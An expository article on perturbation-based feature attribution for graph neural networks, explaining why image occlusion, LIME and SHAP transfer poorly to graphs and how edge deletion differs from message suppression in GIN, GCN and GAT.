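# Perturbation-based feature attribution for graph neural networks, and why image occlusion does not carry over to graphs

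## Graph neural networks, attribution scores and image occlusion

A graph is a set of objects and the links between them, and a graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. Chemists use GNNs to estimate the properties of molecules, and online shops use them to recommend products. Like most neural networks, a GNN does not explain its predictions. Perturbation-based feature attribution is one way to explain them. It scores each part of the input by changing that part, running the network again, and measuring how much the prediction changes. In image recognition, for example, a researcher can cover part of a photograph of a dog with a grey square and check whether the classifier still labels it a dog. The same method runs into problems on graphs.

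### Graphs and the predictions made from them

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. In a citation network, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. In a molecule, they are atoms and chemical bonds. The number of edges at a node is its degree. Software often stores the edges as an adjacency matrix A, a square table with one row and one column per node, in which the entry Aᵢⱼ is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j and 0 otherwise. Each node i usually also has a list of numbers xᵢ, called its features. Cora, a citation network often used in GNN papers, has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links and 1,433 features per paper, which record the words in it.

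The three relevant tasks are node classification, graph classification and link prediction. In node classification, the network assigns a class to each node, such as one of seven subjects for each paper in Cora. In graph classification, it assigns a label to the whole graph. The MUTAG dataset, for example, contains 4,337 molecules, each labeled by whether it causes mutations in a species of bacterium. In link prediction, the network estimates whether an edge should exist between two nodes, such as a customer and a product.

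The tasks use mostly the same model. *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers* (Tanis, Giannella and colleagues, 2024) describes a GNN as an encoder followed by a decoder. The encoder turns each node into a fairly short vector, its embedding, and does nearly all the processing. The decoder can be very simple. To classify a node, it multiplies the embedding by a learned matrix and applies a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. To classify a graph, it first adds up the embeddings of all the nodes. To predict a link, it takes the dot product of the two nodes' embeddings and maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

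### One layer of message passing

The encoder computes embeddings by message passing. Every node v starts with a vector hᵥ, which is just its features (or a processed version of them), and each layer of the network replaces that vector with a new one. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break a layer into three steps:

1. **Message.** For each edge, the layer computes a message from the current vectors of the two nodes and, where edges come in several types, from the type. In the simplest designs the message is the neighbour's vector, perhaps multiplied by a learned matrix.
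2. **Aggregation.** Each node combines the messages from its neighbours into a single vector. The combining function has to ignore order and accept any number of messages, because neighbours come in no particular order and some nodes have two of them while others have hundreds. Sums, means and maxima all qualify.
3. **Update.** The layer merges the combined message with the node's own previous vector and passes the result through a non-linear function. The output is the node's new vector.

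When the aggregation is a weighted sum, the whole layer fits on one line:

hᵥ′ = UPDATE( hᵥ , Σᵤ cᵤᵥ · MSG(hᵤ) )

The sum runs over the neighbours u of node v, and the coefficient cᵤᵥ weights the message from u. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) write three common designs in roughly this form. Of the differences between these designs, the coefficient matters most for attribution.

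The Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) uses a plain sum, so every neighbour's coefficient is 1. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, chose the sum because it preserves the number of neighbours of each kind. An atom with one carbon and one oxygen neighbour gets the same mean message as an atom with two of each, but a different sum. The node's own vector has a weight of 1 + ε, where ε is a small number that the designer fixes or the network learns.

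*Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the Graph Convolutional Network (GCN). The GCN gives every node an extra edge to itself, so that the sum includes the node's own vector. It sets cᵤᵥ = 1/√(dᵤdᵥ), where dᵤ and dᵥ are the degrees of nodes u and v, counting this extra edge. A message from a node with many edges therefore counts for less than one from a node with few.

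In a Graph Attention Network (GAT) the coefficients depend on what the nodes contain. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, use a small learned function to compute a raw score eᵤᵥ from the vectors of u and v, and then apply a softmax over all the neighbours of v and v itself:

αᵤᵥ = exp(eᵤᵥ) / Σₖ exp(eₖᵥ)

These attention weights add up to one at every node, so a larger weight on one neighbour leaves less for the rest. A later variant, GATv2, computes the raw score differently but keeps the softmax.

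For example, suppose node v has three neighbours, a, b and c. Counting each node's extra self-edge, v has degree 4, and a, b and c have degrees 2, 4 and 9. The raw scores for the GAT column are 2 for a, 1 for b, 0 for c and 1 for v.

| Message from | GIN | GCN | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (degree 2) | 1 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| b (degree 4) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| c (degree 9) | 1 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| v itself (degree 4) | 1 + ε | 0.25 | 0.20 |

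In GIN, the coefficient of a is 1 whatever else is attached to v, but in GCN and GAT it depends on which other edges exist, so removing another edge can change it.

### The computation graph

Each layer carries information across one edge, so after K layers a node's vector depends on nodes up to K steps away. The nodes and edges within that reach form the computation graph of the prediction. Ying and colleagues base their method on the observation that this graph and its features fully determine the prediction at a node, so an explanation can ignore everything outside it. This is not quite true of GCN, because its coefficients use the degrees of the outermost nodes, which also count edges that lead out of the computation graph. A link prediction depends on the surroundings of both endpoints, and for graph classification the computation graph is the entire graph.

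The reach is usually short. Kipf and Welling used two layers for most of their experiments. Repeated aggregation makes the vectors of neighbouring nodes more and more alike until they are hard to distinguish, a problem known as oversmoothing. Tanis and colleagues varied the depth of three standard designs. On graphs where neighbours tend to share a class, with only 1% of nodes labelled, accuracy peaked mildly at around four to six layers. On graphs where neighbours tend to differ in class, with 80% of nodes labelled, accuracy fell steadily with depth. Still, two steps can reach many nodes if one neighbour has many connections.

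### Attribution, and two questions about a part

An attribution scores each part of an input (a node, an edge, a feature) by how much it contributed to one prediction. An explainer is a method that produces such scores for a trained model or picks out a small subgraph as the explanation. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) sorts the explainers for single predictions into four families. Gradient-based methods compute how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the input. Decomposition methods divide up the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer. Surrogate methods fit a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. Perturbation methods change the input and measure how the output changes. The last two families overlap because fitting a surrogate requires perturbed inputs.

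Ying and colleagues object to using GAT's attention weights as attributions because an edge has the same weight whichever node's prediction is being explained, although it may be essential to one prediction and irrelevant to another. Each layer also has its own weights, and there is no obvious rule for choosing among them, so Ying and colleagues had to average over layers in their comparison.

A perturbation is any change that an experimenter makes to the input, or to the model's computation on it, to observe the change in the output. It can test whether the prediction falls when a part is removed and everything else is kept, or whether the prediction holds when only that part is kept. Di Mauro and colleagues call these necessity and sufficiency, and the field scores whole explanations on both, as deletion fidelity and retention fidelity.

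Removing a feature and keeping only that feature can give very different estimates of its importance. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes a study in which 52 people were told a story about three men who earn money according to the best quiz result among them. The first man gets five questions right, the second four and the third none, so the group earns $5. The group would still earn $5 without the second man, which makes his contribution look like zero, but he would earn $4 alone, which makes him look nearly as good as the whole group. A GNN layer that aggregates by taking the maximum would behave the same way if two neighbours sent it a 5 and a 4.

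Parts that only work together produce the opposite pattern. If a prediction depends on a ring of atoms, removing any one bond breaks the ring, so every bond scores high on removal. But no single bond makes a ring, so they all score low on retention. An explainer that reports one number per part has to use one of these scores or combine them.

### Covering part of a picture

The image version of the removal test is older than most work on GNNs. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to know whether an image classifier locates the object in a photograph or relies on the surroundings. They covered part of the picture with a grey square, recorded the classifier's probability for the correct class, then moved the square and repeated. Plotting these probabilities by the square's position gives a heat map of the picture.

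In one example of image occlusion, a square covers part of a photograph of a Pomeranian and a ball. In most positions of the square, the classifier's top answer remains "pomeranian", but when the square hides the dog's face and leaves the ball visible, the answer changes to "tennis ball". In another example, a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer responds to the text on the car, yet the class probability is most sensitive to the wheel. That result would have been hard to guess from the feature alone. The method is attractive because it measures the output directly and needs no access to the inside of the network.

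The experimenter has to choose the patch size. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares occlusion maps for patches from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels and reports 35 by 35 as a good trade-off between sharpness and smoothness. In some regions of its maps, covering the picture raises the score for a class, possibly because those regions hold evidence for a competing class. Occlusion requires one run of the network per patch position. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a 35-pixel patch that moves in steps of 8 pixels takes 576 runs, which is little computation for a modern classifier.

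But sliding a single patch across an image only tests the effect of removing a region, and only one region at a time. If a photograph contained two dogs, covering either one might change the model's output very little.

### Switching many regions on and off: LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) deals with this by hiding several regions at once, in many random combinations. It comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. For an image it works as follows:

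1. A standard segmentation algorithm divides the picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. LIME draws random lists of ones and zeros, with one entry per superpixel. For each list it makes a copy of the picture in which the superpixels marked 1 stay as they are and those marked 0 turn grey.
3. The classifier runs on every copy and returns the probability of the class in question.
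4. LIME gives each copy z a weight according to its distance D from the original picture x, namely exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²), so that lightly altered copies count for more. The constant σ sets how fast the weight falls off.
5. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the ones and zeros, under a limit on how many superpixels may have a non-zero coefficient. The coefficients are the attributions.

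Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on Google's Inception network with a limit of ten superpixels. The network's top three answers for one picture were electric guitar (probability 0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21), and LIME produced a separate set of superpixels for each. The guitar was acoustic, but the superpixels for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which makes the error understandable. Each explanation took about ten minutes at the time.

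They also tested whether such pictures help people. They deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is decent evidence that LIME can expose a crude, planted flaw to people with some training in machine learning. It is weaker evidence about whether the individual scores are right when nobody knows the answer in advance.

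Ribeiro and colleagues state two limits of this design. A linear model cannot faithfully describe a classifier that is strongly non-linear even close to the image being explained. Superpixels must also be able to represent what the classifier responds to. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, no list of present and absent superpixels will explain the label.

### Averaging over coalitions: SHAP

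SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee, uses a rule from game theory to divide credit for an output among the parts of a model's input. A coalition is a subset of the parts that the experimenter keeps while removing the rest. The experimenter starts with an empty coalition, adds the parts one at a time in some order, and records how much the output changes as each one joins. A part's Shapley value is the average change it produces over all possible orders.

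In the example of the three men and the quiz, the first man adds $5 if he joins before the second man and only $1 if he joins after him. Each happens in half of the orders, so his value is $3. The second man adds $4 or nothing, which averages to $2, and the third man never adds anything. These values sum to the $5 that the group earned, whereas the three single-removal scores ($1, $0 and $0) sum to only $1. Lundberg and Lee report that people's own answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods they compared. They also proved that, given a definition of what it means for a part to be absent, only one additive scoring rule satisfies three conditions: the scores add up to the output, absent parts get zero, and a part's score does not drop if the model changes so that the part contributes more.

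The number of coalitions doubles with each added part, so a picture with 50 superpixels has more than 10¹⁵, too many to test them all. Kernel SHAP, one of the practical versions, therefore runs the model on a sample of coalitions and fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the exact solution gives the Shapley values. In a test on handwritten digits, Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain why a network classified an "8" as an 8 and not a 3, then masked the 20% of pixels that, according to the scores, would do most to change the 8 into a 3.

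### What goes in the gap

An image classifier expects a full grid of pixels, so each of these methods must fill the removed region with a baseline value. Zeiler and Fergus used grey. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), later work replaced the grey square with a patch of random pixels. Descriptions of the baseline differ even for LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues grey the superpixel out, Lundberg and Lee describe an average of the neighbouring pixels, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) describes a predefined reference colour. SHAP instead uses the model's expected output given the parts that are present, averaging over the absent parts as they vary in the data. With every part absent, this is the model's average prediction, and the scores add up to the difference between that average and the actual output.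 This expectation is hard to compute properly, so in practice the missing parts often take values from other examples or their own mean values.

The choice affects the scores because a photograph with grey patches looks unnatural. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) calls LIME's greyed-out samples unrealistic and fills the gaps with synthetic image content instead. The difference between perturbed inputs and the model's training data is called distribution shift. When the shift is large, the predicted probability may drop mainly because the altered input is unusual, rather than because of the removed part.

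## What image occlusion relies on and graphs lack

An image is in effect a very regular graph in which each pixel is a node joined to the pixels around it, and convolutional networks and GNNs both combine information from neighbours. Despite this similarity, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2020) argue in *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation* that occlusion fails on graphs, because removing even one node or edge can change a graph drastically. Yuan and colleagues list more obstacles in their survey. Together, these objections concern six assumptions behind image occlusion: the input has a fixed size, a neutral filler exists, the input divides into natural patches, its values are continuous, positions correspond from one input to the next, and single parts mean something. Images do not fully satisfy all six either, and some of the assumptions matter only to certain explainers.

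### Fixed size

Covering part of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph with a grey square doesn't change its size, so the classifier can process it as before. Removing one node from a graph with n nodes also removes the node's edges, and leaves a feature table with n − 1 rows and an adjacency matrix with n − 1 rows and columns. Yuan and colleagues point out that graphs, unlike images, cannot be resized to a common number of nodes and edges. This is a problem for image explainers that train a second network to produce masks.

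The change of size is no obstacle to plain occlusion, because a GNN accepts graphs of any size and can run on the smaller one. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that a convolutional network's filters slide over a contiguous image, so an experimenter has to fill any removed region with something. A vision transformer does not have this limit. It cuts the image into patches and processes them as a set, so it can run with some patches missing. On size alone, then, images and graphs differ only in degree, and graphs may even have the advantage.

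The loss of the edges is more serious. In a GNN, the graph is part of the input and also determines which nodes exchange messages. Suppose that nodes a, b and c form a chain and the prediction concerns c. Removing b removes its features and also cuts the only path from a to c, so a change in the prediction could come from either loss. A grey square in an image cuts no such path, because the filters pass over it as before and the pixels on both sides still feed into the same later layers. A vision transformer with missing patches also keeps a direct connection between every two remaining patches. Because a graph's edges are both input and message routes, "removing an edge" is ambiguous, and Di Mauro and colleagues distinguish deleting the edge from only silencing its message.

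Faber and colleagues tested occlusion on graphs where the correct explanation was known. Each graph was a random tree with either cycles or cliques (groups of nodes all joined to each other) attached, and the attached part was the correct explanation. A five-layer GCN learned to tell the two kinds of graph apart with 99% accuracy. To score each node, they removed its edges, and they then scored each edge by adding the scores of the two nodes it joins. In one graph with a clique, the highest score went to an edge outside the clique. Removing that edge splits the graph in two, and because the training data contained only connected graphs, Faber and colleagues think the split probably disrupted the network's prediction.

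Occlusion was scored across 1,600 graphs by the share of top-ranked edges that belonged to the attached clique or cycle. It scored 0.86 on cliques, against 0.58 for random guessing, and 0.39 on cycles, slightly below random guessing at 0.41. Disconnection is unlikely to be the whole reason for the low score on cycles. Both kinds of graph contain trees that are equally easy to disconnect, and sensitivity analysis, which removes nothing, scored almost the same as occlusion (0.87 on cliques and 0.36 on cycles). Perhaps the network learned to detect cliques and predicted "cycle" whenever it found none. The evidence for "cycle" would then be the absence of a clique, and no edge of the cycle would matter much.

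### A neutral filler

In image occlusion, the grey square is supposed to mean "no information here". An edge has no such value, because a zero in the adjacency matrix already means that there is no bond or no citation. Deleting a bond from a molecule therefore gives the network a different molecule, possibly one that cannot exist, rather than hiding the bond.

Missing edges can also be the reason for a prediction. If a classifier separates trees from graphs with cycles, a tree gets its label because it lacks the edges that would complete a cycle, and deleting edges cannot create one. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) uses trees and cycles as an example of a class change that deletion alone cannot reach. The paper looks for counterfactual explanations, which are small changes to the input that change the predicted class.

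Their paper also shows why a common technique cannot find such edges. Many explainers multiply each entry of the adjacency matrix A by an entry of a mask P and then adjust P by following gradients:

Âᵢⱼ = Pᵢⱼ · Aᵢⱼ, so ∂Âᵢⱼ/∂Pᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ

When an edge is missing, Aᵢⱼ is zero, so the gradient is also zero and the search never changes that entry. XPlore, a method by De Sanctis and colleagues, instead masks a fully connected graph and uses the real adjacency matrix as the mask's starting point, so the search can add or remove any edge.

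Allowing edges to be added makes the search much larger. Cora, for example, has roughly 670 missing edges for every existing one. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and colleagues, 2026) uses link prediction models to propose which missing edges to add.

Images do not have a neutral filler either. Jain and colleagues blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in photographs and found that the predictions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, shifted towards classes such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze". Once a quarter of the picture was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to what remained. When they ran LIME on this network with eight filler colours, the top-ranked regions for different colours agreed barely more than random explanations would.

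Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared eleven fillers, including noise, single values and local averages. None both removed the information and kept the image close to the training data. With most fillers, the network confidently predicted some class even for an image made entirely of filler. The same problem arises in medical images, where *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) reports no clear criterion for choosing a reliable replacement value. The absence of something can count as evidence in images too, but according to *What is Missing?* (2026), standard attributions for the predicted class fail to reveal most of this evidence.

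Arbitrary baselines are therefore a weakness of occlusion tests on both images and graphs. With images, though, an experimenter can repeat the test with black, grey, blur and noise, and put more trust in a region that stays important throughout. This check isn't available for edges in the adjacency matrix, because the only alternative to an edge being present is its absence.

There are more options inside the network. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) introduces GraphMask, which keeps a masked edge in the graph but replaces its message with a learned vector. It keeps the edge because a GNN can be very sensitive to structural change, and an edge whose message is useless may still matter for normalisation. The learned vector is probably the closest thing graphs have to the grey patch used in image occlusion, although it has to be trained first.

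### Natural patches

Neighbouring pixels often belong to the same object, and a square of 35 by 35 pixels covers the same area wherever it lies. Graphs do have distances, measured in steps along edges, so Yuan and colleagues go slightly too far when they write that graphs have no such locality information. But they also note that nodes have different numbers of neighbours, which means that a region of a given radius has no typical size. The region within one step of a node could contain two nodes or several thousand, so removing it could change the graph slightly or delete most of it.

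There is also no standard way to cut a graph into pieces. The pieces could be single edges, nodes, nodes with all their neighbours, or tightly connected groups found by a clustering algorithm. LIME has a further problem because it gives more weight to perturbed inputs that are close to the original, and Yuan and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as close for a graph. The number of edges that differ is an imperfect measure, because removing one edge from a dense cluster may change almost nothing, while removing one from a chain splits it in two.

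However, patches are less natural on images than they look. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* tests LIME on a classifier of scanned documents, using invoices, budgets and forms. The experimenters ran LIME repeatedly on the same page and measured how well the region rankings agreed, with 1 for perfect agreement. They also ran an insertion test, which uncovers the regions in order of importance and gives a high score if the classifier's confidence rises quickly.

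| Way of cutting up the page | Agreement between runs | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Boxes around text | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| Text boxes and 30 by 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.27 |

Some of this is probably due to the number of regions, since a few large ones are easier to rank consistently than hundreds of small ones. Still, superpixels are the usual choice for LIME on images, and on documents a plain grid of sixteen rectangles beat them on both measures.

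The difference between images and graphs is therefore a matter of degree and varies by field. Chemists already divide molecules into functional groups, such as NO₂, which is known to cause mutations, and these groups could play the same role in molecules as text boxes do in documents. Citation and social networks have no units as obvious.

### Continuous values

An experimenter can dim a pixel by any amount. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) makes use of this with a mask that assigns each pixel u a number m(u) between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the new pixel value is

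m(u) · x(u) + (1 − m(u)) · μ

where x(u) is the original value and μ is a constant colour. Two other versions mix in random noise or blur the picture more strongly where m(u) is low. In all three, a half-masked pixel is still an ordinary pixel, and a half-faded photograph of a dog still looks like a dog.

In an ordinary graph, an edge either exists or does not. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a soft mask on the adjacency matrix destroys this discreteness. For the same reason, they rule out input optimisation, which produces an abstract picture of a class by adjusting pixels step by step. Ying and colleagues object to gradients because, on discrete inputs, they can be very large but only over very small intervals. A gradient measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, but explaining an edge's importance requires measuring the effect of removing it completely.

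Pixel values vary continuously, whereas an edge in most graph data is either present or absent. The exceptions are graphs with weighted edges, such as a road network with traffic volumes. This difference matters for gradient methods and learned masks, but hardly for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which switch whole parts of the input on and off. Most GNNs can compute with an edge of strength 0.5, because the strength is just another factor in the weighted sum. It is less clear what their output then means, and this causes what Yuan and colleagues call the "introduced evidence" problem of soft masks.

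### Aligned positions

Every picture of a given size has a pixel in row 50 and column 80. This makes it possible to average a set of pictures, or to fill a gap with pixels from the same place in another picture, as practical versions of SHAP often do. The nodes of a graph have no such order, so atom 7 in one molecule has no counterpart in another. The atoms of a ten-atom molecule can be numbered in 3,628,800 ways, all of which describe the same molecule, and a GNN gives the same output for each.

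Finding counterparts means matching the graphs by structure, which is hard. Ying and colleagues faced this problem when combining the explanations of several nodes of the same class into one typical pattern. They pick a reference node for the class and align the other explanations with that node's explanation. This alignment is closely related to finding the largest subgraph that several graphs share, which is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. Their approach is practical only because each explanation is small.

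Even an average graph is difficult to define. In *Improving the quality of rule-based GNN explanations*, Kamal, Vincent and colleagues rejected one method for computing it because the user has to fix the number of nodes in advance, the result may not be a realistic graph, and the method cannot handle discrete labels such as atom types. They use a median graph instead, the graph in the set with the smallest average distance to the others. A median graph is realistic because it is a real example, but it does not provide a value to put in place of one missing edge.

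Unlike images, graphs have no built-in alignment with one another, but the consequences are limited. Explaining one prediction on one graph requires no alignment, because the experimenter can number that graph's edges in any order and keep the numbering for all the runs. The lack of alignment matters when an explainer takes replacement parts from other graphs or summarises many explanations. Photographs are not perfectly aligned either, since the same position may show an ear in one picture of a dog and grass in another.

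### Meaning in single parts

When a grey square hides a dog's face in an image, a viewer can name what is missing. In many graphs, however, the nodes have no features or identical ones, and the label depends only on how the nodes are connected. Yuan and colleagues argue that studying such nodes one by one may be meaningless. They prefer explanations based on motifs, which are small patterns that recur in a network, and walks, which are the paths along which messages travel to a node.

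Ying and colleagues point out that in some tasks an edge matters only when another path connects the same two nodes, so that the edge and the path form a cycle. Removing the edge breaks that cycle, but has no effect if the other path is already missing. Because the edge's contribution depends on whether the path is present, they conclude that a linear combination of individual contributions cannot model the joint effect. This objection applies to the linear model in LIME as much as to removing edges one at a time.

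Joint effects also occur in images, though less strongly. A single pixel means nothing by itself, which is why image explainers use patches, and if a photograph shows two dogs, covering one can leave the prediction unchanged because the other is still visible. I expect joint effects to be more common in graphs, because the class often depends on a whole ring or clique. When all nodes have the same features, replacing a node's features with the average changes nothing, so only the graph's structure is left to perturb.

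Explanations are also harder for people to check on graphs than on images. A heat map that highlights the lawn instead of the dog immediately looks wrong, but a mistake is less obvious when the highlighted region is part of a citation network or a protein. Yuan and colleagues add that in chemistry and biology, even experts may not know the right answer.

### What carries over

Node features are easier to perturb than graph structure. They form a table of numbers in which each column means the same thing for every node, even though the rows have no order. An experimenter can replace one entry, or one column throughout the computation graph, without changing any edges.

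The filler still needs some care. Ying and colleagues point out that masking with zeros can miss an important feature if its value is already close to zero. In Cora, for instance, setting the entry for an absent word to zero would show no effect even if the absence of the word mattered. They therefore draw the replacement from the values that the feature takes in the data:

X = Z + (X_S − Z) ⊙ F

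Here X_S holds the original features, Z holds the randomly drawn ones, F is a mask with one entry per feature, and ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. The mask keeps the original value where F is 1 and replaces it with the drawn value where F is 0. Values from other examples can be used here because each column holds the same feature in every example. As with images, the mixture can still be unrealistic, for example if a drawn value does not fit the features that stay.

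Perturbation methods can be applied to edges by representing each edge as 1 when present and 0 when removed. A graph with 30 edges becomes a list of 30 ones, and any method that works with lists of ones and zeros can then run on it. *PyG 2.0* (Fey, Sunil and colleagues, 2025) describes how a widely used GNN library does this. Captum, a general collection of attribution tools, cannot handle a list of edges directly because the list is not differentiable. The library therefore wraps the GNN so that its inputs are the node features and a mask with one number per edge, all initially 1. In every layer, the wrapper multiplies each message by the number for its edge. This lets Captum compute scores for edges, but the scores describe the effect of weakening messages on an unchanged graph, which may differ from the effect of deleting the edges.

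### A LIME-based comparison from 2021

Image methods did surprisingly well in an early comparison. Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki (2021), in *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks by Extending Explainability Methods*, adapted three of them to score edges. Their version of LIME picks edges at random and multiplies the messages on those edges by a weight between 0 and 1. As on images, the scores are the coefficients of a linear model fitted to the results. The other two, saliency maps and Grad-CAM, use gradients. They compared these methods with GNNExplainer (Ying and colleagues' method, which learns a mask over all edges at once), removing one edge at a time, and random scores.

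They ran three tests:

- **House motifs.** A GCN classifies nodes in an artificial graph to which 80 five-node "houses" are attached. The score is the share of the house's edges among the five top-ranked edges.
- **Benzene rings.** Another GNN predicts whether a molecule from the QM9 dataset is aromatic, which in this test depends only on whether it contains a benzene ring. The score is again the share of correct edges that the explainer finds.
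- **Removal.** On Cora, a network of co-authors and a network of Amazon products, the experimenters delete the five top-ranked edges one after another. The score is the area under the curve of the drop in the GNN's output, so higher is better.

| Test | LIME | Saliency maps | Grad-CAM | GNNExplainer | One edge at a time | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
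| Benzene | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Removal, Cora | 2.13 | 1.78 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 2.14 | 0.18 |
| Removal, co-authors | 1.55 | 1.14 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 1.59 | 0.02 |
| Removal, Amazon | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0 |

Kasanishi and colleagues conclude that LIME is the best choice for real data. On the Amazon data, it took 79 seconds on average, while removing one edge at a time took 705. They attribute LIME's accuracy to perturbing several edges together, which accounts for interactions. The benzene result fits that explanation, but the removal test does not, because removing single edges did just as well in that test.

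That test also favours methods of this type because it scores a ranking by deleting edges, which is how the one-at-a-time method builds its ranking. A high score is therefore close to guaranteed. The benzene test is better evidence because the right answer comes from chemistry, but it covers only one task and one model. The comparison included only one explainer designed for graphs, and many others have appeared since. Still, the comparison shows that the six differences do not make image methods useless on graphs.

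LIME fell furthest behind the other methods on the houses. Kasanishi and colleagues suggest that the nodes in that graph have no features, so the edges carry no meaningful information and weakening the messages has little effect. Removing edges did better there (0.80 against 0.67), which fits their explanation because deletion also changes the degrees that a GCN uses in its coefficients. But saliency maps scored 0.91 on the same graph using only gradients with respect to the messages, so the messages must have carried something useful.

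## What removing an edge or a node does inside the network

Suppose a node receives the messages 2, 4 and 9 from its three neighbours and averages them, which gives 5. An experimenter wants to measure how much the first two edges matter. If the experimenter deletes them from the graph, the node has one neighbour left and the average rises to 9. If the experimenter keeps the edges but sets their messages to zero, the node still has three neighbours and the average falls to (0 + 0 + 9)/3 = 3. The method of removal therefore determines even the direction of the measured effect.

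Structural deletion takes an edge out of the graph, so the network recomputes everything that depends on which edges exist, including node degrees, the coefficients of a GCN and the attention weights of a GAT. Message suppression keeps the edge but sets its message to zero, which leaves the degrees and coefficients in that layer unchanged. Di Mauro and colleagues worked out when the choice between the two matters and measured how much it affects tests of explainers.

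### When the two operations agree

If the node in the example adds its messages instead of averaging them, it starts at 15 and drops to 9 either way. Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two operations give the same output, for every graph and every set of removed edges, if each layer meets two conditions:

1. Adding a zero message never changes the aggregate. A sum meets this condition, but a mean does not, because each zero still counts in the denominator.
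2. The coefficient of a remaining message does not depend on which other edges exist.

The decoder must also use only the final node vectors. The proof goes layer by layer. Both versions start from the same node features, so the remaining messages in the first layer are the same. Under the two conditions, the aggregates are then equal, and so are the vectors entering the second layer. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the final node vectors and the decoder's output are equal too.

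GIN meets both conditions. GCN and GAT use sums but fail the second condition, because GCN's coefficients depend on node degrees and GAT's depend on a softmax over the neighbours. The two operations can still agree when a layer fails both conditions, as when a node multiplies each of its n messages by n and then averages them.

In the earlier comparison of GIN, GCN and GAT, node v has neighbours a, b and c of degrees 2, 4 and 9. The table shows how removing the edge from a affects the weight of each message that still reaches v.

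| Message from | GCN, suppression | GCN, deletion | GAT, suppression | GAT, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| c | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| v itself | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Total | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 1.00 |

If every message equals 1, the bottom row is also the aggregate at v. Before the removal, it was 1.02 in the GCN and 1 in the GAT. Deleting the edge doesn't change the GAT's aggregate, because the other attention weights increase so that they still sum to 1. Suppressing the message instead cuts the aggregate by more than half. Depending on the method used, an experimenter could conclude that a's edge is irrelevant or that it is the most important one at the node.

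For layers that use a sum, the gap between the two aggregates at node v in the first layer is

Δᵥ = Σᵤ [ cᵤᵥ(without the removed edges) − cᵤᵥ(with them) ] · MSG(xᵤ)

where the sum runs over the surviving edges only. The removed edges contribute nothing to either aggregate, so the whole gap comes from messages that the experimenter never meant to touch. In the example it is about 0.15 for the GCN and 0.53 for the GAT. A larger change in the coefficients does not always mean a larger gap, since the changes can cancel. If the coefficients of two messages, 1 and −1, both rise by 2, the gap is zero. In later layers the formula no longer applies, because the node vectors themselves already differ.

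Di Mauro and colleagues checked the theory on untrained networks by removing every possible set of edges from a small irregular graph and recording the largest change in the output. The networks included GraphSAGE, which can aggregate by sum or mean.

| Network | Zero messages change nothing | Coefficients ignore other edges | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | yes | yes | 0 |
| GraphSAGE with sum | yes | yes | 0 |
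| GCN | yes | no | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | yes | no | 0.715 |
| GraphSAGE with mean | no | yes | 0.410 |

The two GraphSAGE networks share the same weights, so the difference between them comes only from the aggregator. The sizes of the gaps mean little because the weights are random.

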